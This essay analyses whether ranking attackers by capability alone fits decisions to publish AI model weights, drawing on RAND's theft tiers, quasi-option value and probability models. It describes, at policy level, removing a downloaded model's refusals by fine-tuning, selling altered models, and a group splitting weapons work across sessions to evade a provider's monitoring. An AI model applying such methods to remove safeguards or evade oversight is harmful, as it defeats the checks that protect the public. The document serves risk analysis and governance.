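# Whether Attacker Tiers Based Only on Capability Fit Decisions to Release AI Model Weights

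## What attacker tiers measure and why they leave out intentions

The developer of a new AI model has to decide who may use it, and on what terms. Under closed access, people use the model only through a service that the developer can monitor, restrict or switch off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download, run and change the model. In a staged release, selected users get the model first, and the public gets the weights later, if at all.

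Some of the people who obtain a model may use it to do harm, so developers and their advisers try to work out who they might be. They often sort possible attackers into capability tiers by skill, money, staff, equipment and time, without considering what the attackers want. This method comes from military intelligence and computer security, which use it to plan defences. Publishing weights is a different kind of decision, and the method may or may not suit it.

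A model's weights contain the results of almost all the expensive work that goes into making it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it. RAND priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, about four to every three words). An attacker might be able to infer the architecture, which is the structure that engineers fix before training starts, from the weights.

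The developer of a closed model can tighten filters, watch for suspicious use, cancel an account or shut the service down. None of this works on a copy stored on someone else's machine. According to James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), written for a master's degree at Tsinghua University, a hostile user with such a copy can disable external filters, remove the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning (a short round of further training), or add harmful abilities that the model did not have, all out of the developer's sight. Zhang grants that "open" and "closed" are crude names for a spectrum, but draws the line at publishing the weights because the developer has no controls after that.

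Staged release delays crossing that line. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, explained in its 2024 report on open models that vetted researchers might get the weights while the general public does not, which leaves time for safety research and for risks to emerge before access widens. The research may take weeks, months or sometimes years.

### The five operational capacity tiers

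Google DeepMind's safety policy and Zhang's thesis both draw on five tiers from the RAND study, which calls them operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5). RAND drew them up in consultation with experts after interviewing 32 people from AI companies, the security industry and government. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprinted the definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* and used the tiers to plan how to protect research know-how.

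| Tier | Staff | Time | Budget | Equipment and access | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target | Individual professional hackers |
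| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have less of it but start with access | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
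| OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

The figures are rough ceilings, so an operation belongs to OC2 if it is about as capable as one professional with several weeks and $10,000, or somewhat less capable. Real attackers vary separately in funding, expertise, headcount and prior access, but RAND deliberately combined these into one scale on which each tier includes the capacities of the tiers below it. RAND warns that the titles are only intuitive examples and that the definitions override them. So although "terrorist" and "disgruntled" both appear under OC3, neither word affects what counts as OC3. The only other trace of motive in the definitions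 is how badly an attacker wants something, which affects its tier only through the people and money it commits. The tiers rank operations, so the same attacker can appear at more than one level. A skilled group making untargeted attacks drops to OC2, and a leading state rises from OC4 to OC5 when it makes an operation a top priority.

RAND made the tiers for planning against theft. It confined its study to the stealing, copying or mimicry of weights from the most advanced models. It listed 38 attack methods, from password guessing to military takeover, and asked experts to score from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each tier. It then described five security levels, each meant to withstand the tier of the same number. The experts scored eight of the methods as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company can use these scores to see roughly which defences it needs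 only if it expects a state to try to steal its weights.

Those feasibility scores account for willingness only in a limited way. RAND takes the attacker's wish to steal the weights as given. Each score combines whether the weakness exists in the target's systems, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would go ahead, given the cost and risk, if the theft required it. Each score also covers only a single operation. RAND points out that many attempts would make at least one success more likely, but the scores don't include the expected number of attempts.

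These simplifications are sensible for theft, because anyone who breaks into a company's servers has already shown a hostile purpose, which someone who downloads a published file has not. The budgets also lose some of their meaning when weights are published, because an OC5 operation spends much of its $1 billion on getting past security, and a hobbyist can download public weights as easily as an intelligence agency can. The tiers could still rank people by what they are able to do with the model afterwards, but RAND set out to grade a different capacity. Google DeepMind's policy, as Zhang quotes it, already separates the two. The company expects actors of low to medium means to gain the most help with weapons of mass destruction, and it thinks these actors are unlikely to threaten theft at the OC3 level.

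RAND also did not offer the tiers as a guide to release. It excluded models whose weights do not need protecting from its study, and said that the decision to publish a future model should depend on whether its risks justify controlling access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise describe the security that a given secret would need against a given class of adversary, and leave each organisation to decide which secrets deserve it.

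### Capability-only planning

Ranking adversaries by capability alone is a much older practice than AI. Under capability-only planning, a defender should prepare for what an adversary could do, whatever the adversary seems to intend. American officers called this the "capabilities doctrine". Harold Kehm's *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, published in the 1950s in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, divided it into two duties. The intelligence officer tells the commander what the enemy can do, and the commander tests each of his own side's options against every one of those capabilities before deciding.

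Earlier officers had instead estimated the enemy's mission and deduced from it what the enemy would do. After the First World War, this came to seem too much like clairvoyance, and too close to guessing the worst and staking everything on the guess. Kehm recalls that shortly before the Second World War, an instructor at the Army's Command and General Staff School settled the case for capabilities with the example of a general from the previous war. The general had changed his mind four times in a single day and issued three different orders, so an intelligence officer who had read his intentions perfectly that morning would have been wrong within hours.

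Military document formats came to reflect the doctrine. The US Army's *Lesson Plan* on the intelligence estimate, which follows a 1986 field manual, gives the document five headings: mission, area of operations, enemy situation, enemy capabilities and conclusions. Intentions have no separate heading. In the joint-service format, *Intelligence Estimate*, the officer likewise judges conditions by their effect on enemy capabilities and on the assigned mission. Civilian intelligence adopted much of this approach. According to Abbot Smith's *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, the CIA had no doctrine of its own when it began producing national estimates, so it frequently borrowed from the armed forces.

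People who invoke the original doctrine now tend to overlook two of its features. First, it allowed judgements of likelihood. Under the Army's manual FM 30-5, the intelligence officer was expected to say which enemy capabilities were more likely to be used, wherever there was evidence, and Kehm complains that people too often forget this. Second, capabilities in the military sense are always relative to circumstances. Kehm's example is the Soviet ability to start a war in Thailand, which depended on whether Thailand had the support of Burma and its treaty allies. An attacker's tier likewise means little until someone specifies what the attacker has to overcome. For theft, that is a company's security team, and for a published model, it is whatever obstacles remain between having the model and doing harm with it.

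The doctrine had critics inside the services, including a Colonel Kirtland, to whom Kehm was in part replying. Kirtland objected that a commander who plans on capabilities alone needs superior force and always makes conservative decisions. He also thought that the method neglected the enemy's potential capabilities. Kehm found serious weaknesses in these arguments but accepted the main thesis, that an estimate should consider both capabilities and intentions, as long as there were safeguards on the use of intentions. The complaint about conservatism also applies to AI, because a developer who prepares for everything that anyone could do with a model will tend not to release the weights.

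A formula from the same decade includes intentions. In *The origin of threat assessment*, Helen Greenhough traces the defence analysts' saying that threat equals capability times intent to a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". Singer was writing about Cold War disarmament and proposed that states hand their weapons over to the United Nations. Because the two terms are multiplied, the perceived threat is zero if either of them is. Greenhough observes that the Soviet threat ended because the intent disappeared when the Soviet state collapsed, although its weapons remained.

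The formula is loose (nobody has units for intent), but it shows exactly what capability-only planning assumes. Write *C* for capability and *I* for intent, and take two actors, A and B, of whom A is the more capable. Singer's product ranks A as the greater threat only if

*I*(A) / *I*(B) > *C*(B) / *C*(A).

If threat is capability times intent, and A is ten times as capable as B, then A ranks higher on both capability and threat as long as A's intent is more than a tenth of B's. If the two are equally hostile, intent cancels out and a planner can ignore it. But if A scores 10 for capability and 0.05 for intent, while B scores 1 and 0.8, their threat scores are 0.5 and 0.8, and B ranks higher. These numbers are invented, but the condition is general. Leaving intent out is harmless when it varies little between actors, or when it varies less than capability does.

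Military planners still had good reasons to leave intentions out. An enemy hides its intentions and may not have settled them, whereas divisions, bombers and ships are hard to conceal. Intentions can also change faster than anyone can build a defence, so a defender who waits for signs of hostility will start too late. The general in the instructor's story changed his intentions in a few hours, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that some of the measures that would protect an AI company's secrets from a leading state could take years to prepare.

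These reasons apply to a particular situation, though. The planners Kehm describes faced one or a few known enemies whose forces they could count. They knew the enemy was hostile but not which of several hostile courses it would choose, so it was sensible to prepare for all of them. A developer considering whether to publish weights faces an unknown number of people it cannot identify. It does not know whether a given person is hostile, and the doctrine was not designed to answer that question.

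### Attackers in AI developers' policies

AI companies have adopted the language of capability unevenly. Zhang surveyed the twelve developers of advanced models that had published frontier safety policies by 21 April 2026. In these policies, companies say which dangerous abilities they will test their models for and what they will do if they find them. Zhang copied every description of an attacker in the fields of offensive hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

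Most of the descriptions are about skill or means. Amazon describes "a non-subject matter expert" in weapons, Anthropic describes people with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and Microsoft describes experts with doctorates. The start-up Magic gives the most exact description, a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million worth of computing on breaking critical infrastructure. Other companies write only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either field. Several leading publishers of open weights, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, are missing from the survey because they have largely not made such disclosures, even though they are the companies most exposed to misuse after release.

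Some attacker descriptions imply a motive through a single word. OpenAI's policy mentions "terrorists", Magic's describes a "malicious" undergraduate, and that of the Emirati company G42 refers to "a determined actor". The word "terrorist" indicates purpose but not skill, whereas "novice" indicates only skill. Zhang objects to using labels alone because nobody can design a test around one. They are also incomplete for a release decision, since none of the passages in the survey estimates how many people fit them or what share of those with the necessary skill would want to use it for harm.

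Zhang's remedy is a taxonomy of six attributes, each with its own tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Redefines what the field thinks possible |
| Prior domain knowledge | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery and innovation |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster doing every job | An institution of 100 or more people |
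| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Five of the attributes have five tiers and infrastructure has four, which allows 12,500 profiles, compared with five steps on the RAND scale. A profile can show that an attacker is strong in one attribute and weak in another. On a single scale, someone who knows a great deal of biology but has no money would count as "moderately capable", and so would a small criminal gang that has money but knows no biology.

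None of the six attributes covers what the actor wants, because Zhang organised the taxonomy around capacities that would help an adversary cause harm with AI, and a motive is not a capacity. As evidence on money, Zhang used a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000, together with the attacks of 11 September 2001 (about $900,000 in 2026 dollars) and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo (about $69 million). One source on time was a database of American terrorism cases. Everyone in these records had already decided to attack, so the records are evidence of how attackers' means vary, but not of what fraction of people with the same means decide to attack.

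One of Zhang's worked examples shows the omission. The "radicalized graduate researcher" is trained in microbiology, works alone with access to a university laboratory, has under $1,000 and only basic experience with AI, and has pursued a harmful aim for several months. Zhang describes this person as ideologically committed, but the profile has no entry for commitment. A graduate student in the same laboratory with no harmful aim would have the same first five entries. The sixth, time horizon, is defined as how long an actor pursues a harmful objective. It has no value for the second student, because even the lowest tier assumes such an objective.

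Leaving out intentions hardly matters for Zhang's purpose. The taxonomy is meant to help evaluators decide whom to recruit for a test, what equipment to give them and how long to let them work, and a test of what a microbiologist can do with a model gives much the same result whatever the microbiologist's motives. Zhang leaves staged release and acceptable levels of risk to later work, but a developer with a finished model has to address them now. The material available to developers, from safety policies to security tiers, mostly describes what people could do.

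A ranking by capability alone gives the right answer about release if a developer who knows only what people at each tier could do with the model would choose the same option as one who also knows how many of them would try to do harm. The options are closed access, staged release and open weights.

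## Irreversible release as a reason to ignore intentions

One reason to plan a release on capabilities alone is that the developer cannot take it back. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights after the developer has published them.
2. Copies will exist for years, and during those years the intentions of the people who have them will change.
3. An estimate of intentions made on the day of release will therefore be out of date for most of the time it has to cover.
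4. So the developer should decide by what people could do with the model, and leave out what they want to do.

Military planners distrusted intentions for a similar reason, but unlike a developer, who cannot undo the release of model weights, a commander who misjudged the enemy could issue new orders.

### Recalling published weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

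*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. It calls release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red risk zones, and developers are supposed to suspend the release of any model in the red zone. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot recall it and must hope for help from the wider ecosystem.

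Outsiders keep some influence over models after publication. Casper and colleagues note that a model becomes much less accessible when services stop offering it. The largest models also need hardware that few people own. Moonshot, the developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that for many people a model they can download is still far from usable. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks governments can still apply export controls, but only at the right chokepoints. Licence terms give weaker control. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited it.

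These measures can keep a model away from people who have not yet downloaded it or who rely on someone else to run it. They do little about a person who has a private copy and enough hardware to run it, so the first premise is true for that person.

### How long a published model stays dangerous

A copy of the weights may last indefinitely, but it adds to the danger only while it lets someone do harm that would be harder without it. Newer models shorten that period. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that leading open models now match the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag held, a frontier model published today would lead other open models in hacking for about half a year, after which an attacker could get similar help elsewhere.

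Better defences also shorten the period, but they develop much faster in some fields than in others. A model that can find flaws in today's software becomes less useful to attackers as engineers fix those flaws. This takes time, because organisations must check and install each patch before it protects them. Biology is probably the slowest case. In the short forum post *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) argues that safety improvements in later models do nothing for earlier ones, and that any biological capability will be just as deadly in 2035 as it is now. The post offers no evidence on how quickly defences might improve. Mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order, which Tse and colleagues mention, could help. Still, people's bodies cannot be updated as software can, so a model's help with a pathogen would plausibly stay useful to an attacker for many years.

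The premise about changing intentions is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for hacking. If a model is dangerous for a year, an estimate of intentions made on the day of release should stay fairly accurate for most of that time. Over twenty years, the estimate could become badly wrong because unforeseen groups and conflicts may appear.

The example of the general who kept changing his mind also doesn't fit this decision well, because he was one man. A developer needs to know roughly how many people in a large group would try to do harm, and that number can stay steady even as individuals change their minds.

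Even if intentions are certain to change, that doesn't mean a developer should ignore them. A twenty-year forecast should have a wider range than a one-year forecast, but it is still informative. Capabilities change too. Tse and colleagues warn that developers have to judge an open model by what a well-resourced user could get out of it through further training, since its abilities at release are only a starting point. Computing power also gets cheaper, and people learn. If change over time disqualified an estimate, a developer would have to discard its capability tiers as well as its estimate of intentions, leaving it no basis for a decision.

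### Quasi-option value

The more careful version of the argument is that a developer should require a stronger case for an irreversible decision than for one it can correct. In the 1970s, environmental economists worked out how much stronger the case should be for projects such as clearing a forest, where planners cannot restore what they destroy and do not yet know what it is worth.

The two founding papers are Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. The paper proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Such planners compare building the road with never building it, and overlook the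 option of waiting to learn more before choosing.

Arrow and Fisher gave the name quasi-option value to what this comparison misses. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as a difference between two values of waiting:

quasi-option value = value of waiting with learning − value of waiting without learning.

In both cases the planner holds off for now and may go ahead later. The cases differ only in whether the planner expects new information before deciding again.

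Suppose, for example, that publishing a model's weights brings 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. Publishing in either period also carries a 10% chance of 150 units of harm. The developer can publish now or wait one period.

| Choice | Result if no harm would follow (90%) | Result if harm would follow (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | 20 − 150 = −130 | 5 |
| Wait, learn the truth, release only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
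| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 10 | 10 − 150 = −140 | −5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing now is worth 20 − 15 = 5, and never releasing is worth 0, so a planner who considered only these two options would release. But if the developer can find out during the first period whether harm would follow, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The developer gives up the first period's benefit but avoids the harm altogether.

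If the developer learns nothing by waiting, its best choice in the second period is to keep the model closed, so waiting is worth 0. The quasi-option value is 9 − 0 = 9. Under Traeger's decision rule, a planner should act now only if the value of acting now, compared with never acting, exceeds the quasi-option value plus any value in being able to act later without new information. That last value is zero here, and releasing now is worth 5, which is less than 9, so the developer should wait. The net gain from waiting is 4. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the term for this net gain instead, which would make the quasi-option value 4 in this example, but the decision is the same under both definitions.

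Without learning, though, releasing now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 0, so releasing now is better, even though the release is exactly as irreversible as before. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, likewise explains that the option to postpone an investment is valuable only because the decision maker expects to learn by waiting. Arrow and Fisher, the founders of the theory, never treated irreversibility as a veto. They wrote that it reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way", in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote against a critic in *Quasi-Option Value*.

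Most real delays would give a developer some knowledge, but not perfect knowledge. Suppose that waiting has a chance *q* of revealing the truth and otherwise reveals nothing. Waiting is then worth 9*q*, which exceeds 5 only if *q* is above 5/9, or about 56%. A developer that delays a release because it is irreversible should be able to say what it expects to learn and why it is likely to learn it in time.

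### What a developer can learn by waiting

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish between information that comes independently of a project and information that comes only from carrying it out. For example, biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants while the forest is still standing, but an oil company probably has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. The case for doing some of a project is stronger when there is no other way to get the information.

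A developer can learn a lot about a model's capabilities before releasing it. The developer can measure how well the model answers questions about pathogens, see what happens when testers retrain it for harmful purposes, and check whether software companies have fixed the flaws the model can find. Learning what the public would do with the model is harder, because some of the evidence comes only from giving people access.

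A developer cannot expect weights published to a small part of the public to stay there, but it can offer the model through a service that it can later restrict. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release partly for this reason. Z.AI, for example, gave vetted security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the model's weights.

Evidence from a monitored service can miss people planning serious attacks, who may avoid the service and wait for the weights, whose safeguards they can remove. A month of logs is also weak evidence of what people will want in ten years. So by delaying release, a developer may learn much more about what its model can do than about who would misuse it.

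This is a problem for the argument that developers can ignore attackers' intentions because release is irreversible. If intentions are impossible to estimate, waiting will not reveal them, and the quasi-option value of a delay comes only from learning about capabilities and defences. But if waiting can reveal something about intentions, the developer has a reason to study them before releasing the weights.

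### The probability of harm

The example also contains a number that no capability tier can supply, the 10% chance of harm. For deliberate misuse, that chance depends on whether anyone tries as well as on whether an attempt would succeed. Call it *p*, and suppose that waiting reveals the truth. Releasing now is better than waiting if

20 − 150*p* > 10(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* has to be below 10/140, or about 7%.

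Suppose testing shows that an attempt would succeed half the time. If there is a 20% chance that someone tries, *p* is 10% and the developer should wait. If that chance is 10%, *p* is 5% and the developer should publish, because releasing now is worth 12.5 and waiting is worth 9.5. The model and the skills of its possible users are the same in both cases, so the change in the estimate of intentions is what reverses the decision. A ranking by capability alone therefore fails the test at the end of the previous section in this case.

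A developer that refuses to estimate intentions still has to use some value for them in the calculation. If it assumes that someone is certain to try, *p* rises to 50%, which makes releasing now worth −55 and waiting worth 5. That may be sensible for some models, but it is still an assumption about intentions and needs evidence like any other.

The developer can safely skip the estimate in one situation. If the harm were 15,000 units instead of 150, waiting would be better whenever *p* was above about 1 in 1,500. People who disagreed widely about intentions might all put the chance higher than that, and they would then agree on waiting. The size of the harm, rather than its irreversibility, makes the estimate unnecessary in that case, because a release that risked only 150 units would be just as impossible to undo.

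Commey's model of release decisions also treats the two matters separately. It compares four policies, from closed access to weights released with minimal restrictions, and applies a one-off penalty to open releases because nobody can recall the copies. The harm done by opportunistic misusers, people who act mainly because access has become easy, is a separate input. Commey ran the model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Closed access was the best policy in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% of those in the highest quarter. The ranges are illustrative, so these percentages do not show how often closed access would be best in reality, but the model's recommendation can depend heavily on how much misuse a release would bring, even though the model already penalizes irreversibility.

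### Irreversible losses from withholding

Critics of withholding weights object that it can also do permanent harm, whereas the example so far has assumed that the developer can always correct a decision to wait. Defenders who lack a capable model during an attack cannot go back and use one. Researchers who need weights to study how models work lose months or years. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a statement by an American company that publishes models, adds that without strong open models, expertise in training and deploying AI may become concentrated in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it. Customers who have built their work around one supplier may also find it hard to leave when an alternative appears.

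Economists have faced this problem in climate policy. A government that waits for better science may avoid wasting money, but the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime stays in the atmosphere for centuries. The OECD chapter describes two irreversibilities here, the unrecoverable cost of acting and the warming caused by delay. In a simple model of the same choice in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, and early action is best when learning is slow and tipping points are close.

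The same adjustment can be made for a model release. The calculation already includes the 10 units that the developer gives up in the first period. If waiting also causes a lasting loss *L* that a later release would not repair, waiting with full learning is worth 9 − *L*, which beats releasing now only if *L* is less than 4. Commey allows for such losses from closed access, including political capture and the simultaneous failure of services that many people depend on. Commey sets them to zero in the baseline but varies them across the 2,048 combinations. Closed access was best in 25.8% of the cases in the lowest quarter of the range of losses and 12.7% of those in the highest quarter.

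The usual reply, which is correct, is that a developer can still release a withheld model later but can never withdraw a published one. Developers do sometimes change their minds. OpenAI announced the largest version of GPT-2 and published it 264 days later. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model held back today can become less risky as the world changes, so new evidence may justify opening it. A developer that wrongly withheld a model can stop the losses from growing by releasing it, but one that wrongly published a model must leave the remedy to others.

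The reply establishes that withholding keeps more choices open, but not that those choices are worth what is lost by waiting. Defenders who get the model late have still lost time they could have spent using it. A late release may also be less useful than an early one, because newer models will have overtaken the released model. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that the stages of a release must move quickly enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant.

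The reply also depends on the developer being willing to release the model later. In the example, waiting is worth 9 units, all of which come from releasing the model in the second period if it proves safe. A developer that learns the model is safe and still keeps it closed gets 0, which is less than the 5 it would have expected from releasing it at the start.

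## Many unknown users: when someone will intend harm

The other main reason to plan on capability alone is that a published model reaches many people the developer will never identify. Across so many people, intent is a rate, the share of those able to cause a given harm who would try to in a given year, rather than one known enemy's hidden decision. If enough people have the ability, even a tiny share makes it almost certain that somebody will try, and the developer can plan for that without knowing who.

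### The chance that at least one person tries

Let *N* be the number of people who could cause a particular harm with the model, and let *q* be the rate of harmful intention, the chance that any one of them tries within a year. The chance that a given person does not try is 1 − *q*. If people decide independently, the chance that none of them tries is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance that at least one does is

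1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

With *q* at one in a million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the formula gives these results:

| People able to cause the harm (*N*) | Expected number who try (*N* × *q*) | Chance that at least one tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

When *N* × *q* is well above 1, a developer is right to plan as if the intention exists. When it is well below 1, that assumption overstates the threat, by a factor of a thousand in the first row. The developer therefore cannot ignore *q* just because *N* is large. With 10 million capable people and a rate of one in 100 million, the chance that at least one intends harm is back to 9.5%. But a rough estimate of *q* is often enough, since for 10 million people every rate above one in a million gives practically the same chance.

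The length of time matters as much as the number of people. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, multiplied the exponent in the same formula by the number of years to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can end it. If each of 100,000 people has a one-in-a-million chance of trying each year, the chance that at least one tries is about 5% over the half-year or so that a leading open model stays ahead of other open models in hacking. Over twenty years, a plausible period for help with a pathogen, it is about 86%.

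Sotos estimated how many people might be able to engineer a dangerous organism by counting the names on scientific articles about genetic techniques, and found about 180,000 with five or more articles in eight years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gave each of 180,000 people a one-in-a-million yearly chance of creating a plague that ends civilisation, which makes civilisation's median survival time 3.8 years. If the work instead required a fortune of $1 billion, only 2,755 people and families could afford it, and the median would be 251 years. The two results differ only because the number of capable people differs. The model assumes that the weapon never fails, and its rate covers accidents as well as malice, so these figures are not forecasts of bioterrorism.

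A model that makes more people capable raises *N*. If it let 180,000 people do what previously took a billion dollars, *N* × *q* would rise 65-fold even if no one became more hostile.

Forecasting such a rise is difficult. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks from four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. AI can raise all four. The first factor counts would-be attackers, so it corresponds to *N* × *q*. When nine security experts estimated the effect of AI on one kind of ransomware attack, they disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities of success. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues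 note that this may partly be because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas a count has no upper limit.

For ransomware and fraud, the expected number of attackers, *N* × *q*, was far above 1 before any of these models existed. Someone will try whether or not the developer publishes the weights, so the developer needs to know how many more attacks the release would cause. If the number of capable people doubles from 10 million to 20 million, the chance of at least one attempt hardly changes, but the expected number of attackers rises from 10 to 20. The chance of at least one attempt is more useful for a harm such as an engineered pandemic, where a single success would be a catastrophe.

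An attempt may also fail. If each one succeeds with probability *s*, *q* × *s* replaces *q* in the formula. If ten attempts are expected and each has a 1% chance of success, someone will almost certainly try, but the chance that anyone succeeds is 9.5%.

### Independent choices and a constant rate

The formula treats each person's choice as independent, but people who want to do harm recruit and imitate one another. Suppose that 10 million people belong to 10,000 groups of 1,000, and that the members of each group always decide alike. If each group has a one-in-a-million chance of turning hostile in a given year, the expected number of hostile people is still ten. But the chance of having any hostile people falls from over 99.99% to about 1%, and when there are any, there are at least a thousand. Assuming independence can therefore overstate how often someone will try to do harm and understate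 how many people will try at once.

The formula also uses the same rate for everyone. Sotos points out that, for a given average rate, differences between people can only raise the chance that someone acts. In the extreme case, a person acquires the skill in order to do the harm. That person's rate is 1, which makes an attempt certain whatever everyone else's rates are.

Uncertainty about the rate has the opposite effect. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that *q* is one in 100,000 and a 90% chance that it is one in 100 million. The average is about one in a million, and putting that into the formula for 10 million people gives a chance of over 99.99% that someone will try. But the chance is almost 100% at the higher rate and only 9.5% at the lower one, and weighting these two results by their probabilities gives about 19%. A developer that puts its best guess for *q* into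 the formula can therefore become far too confident that someone will try. It should calculate the result for each plausible rate and then take the weighted average.

### How many people can run the model

The number of downloads is a poor guide to *N*, because many people who download a very large model cannot run it. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for Kimi K3, and a user also needs the skill to set up and maintain the system. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. If only one in a hundred of 10 million interested people can run a model, *N* is at most 100,000. If one person in a million intends harm, the chance that someone tries then falls from near certainty to 9.5%.

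Hardware is a weaker barrier for some capable models. The security writer Joshua Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that an attacker could run Z.AI's GLM-5.2 privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips, and he expects compressed versions to need less hardware. Also, only one person needs the skill to remove a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues warn that a professional team can remove them and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to download.

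People without the hardware can use a company that hosts open models. This raises *N* again, but someone else's servers handle the requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on abuse of its Claude models, alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days from customers who believed they were using Kimi. It alleges that DeepSeek forwarded requests too, including some that exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic competes with both companies, but if its account is right, these customers had much less privacy than if they had run the models on their own machines.

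Saxe expects a black market in hosted open models to develop. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground marketplaces already sell altered models and AI hacking services. But buyers have to trust criminals. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly supplied a different model and stole customers' login details.

The number of capable people, *N*, can also grow after a release. In Sotos's model, growth of 1% a year cuts a median survival time of 600 years to about 190. Growth that slow would have little effect over a few months.

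### What a provider can learn from its users

Under closed access, a provider can infer users' intent from their behavior and close the accounts of those who seem to intend harm. If it stops a share *d* of those who try to do harm, the expected number who get through is *N* × *q* × (1 − *d*). With ten expected attackers, stopping 90% still leaves a 63% chance that at least one gets through. The provider has to stop 99% to reduce that chance to 9.5%, so a service with many users needs very good monitoring if a single success would be a catastrophe.

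Anthropic's report describes hacking, fraud, weapons work and other misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session would reveal it. Anthropic still worked out what they were doing, and learned that they had test-fired a rocket because they came back within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to outside partners. If the group had used a private copy of an open model, the model's developer would have seen none of this.

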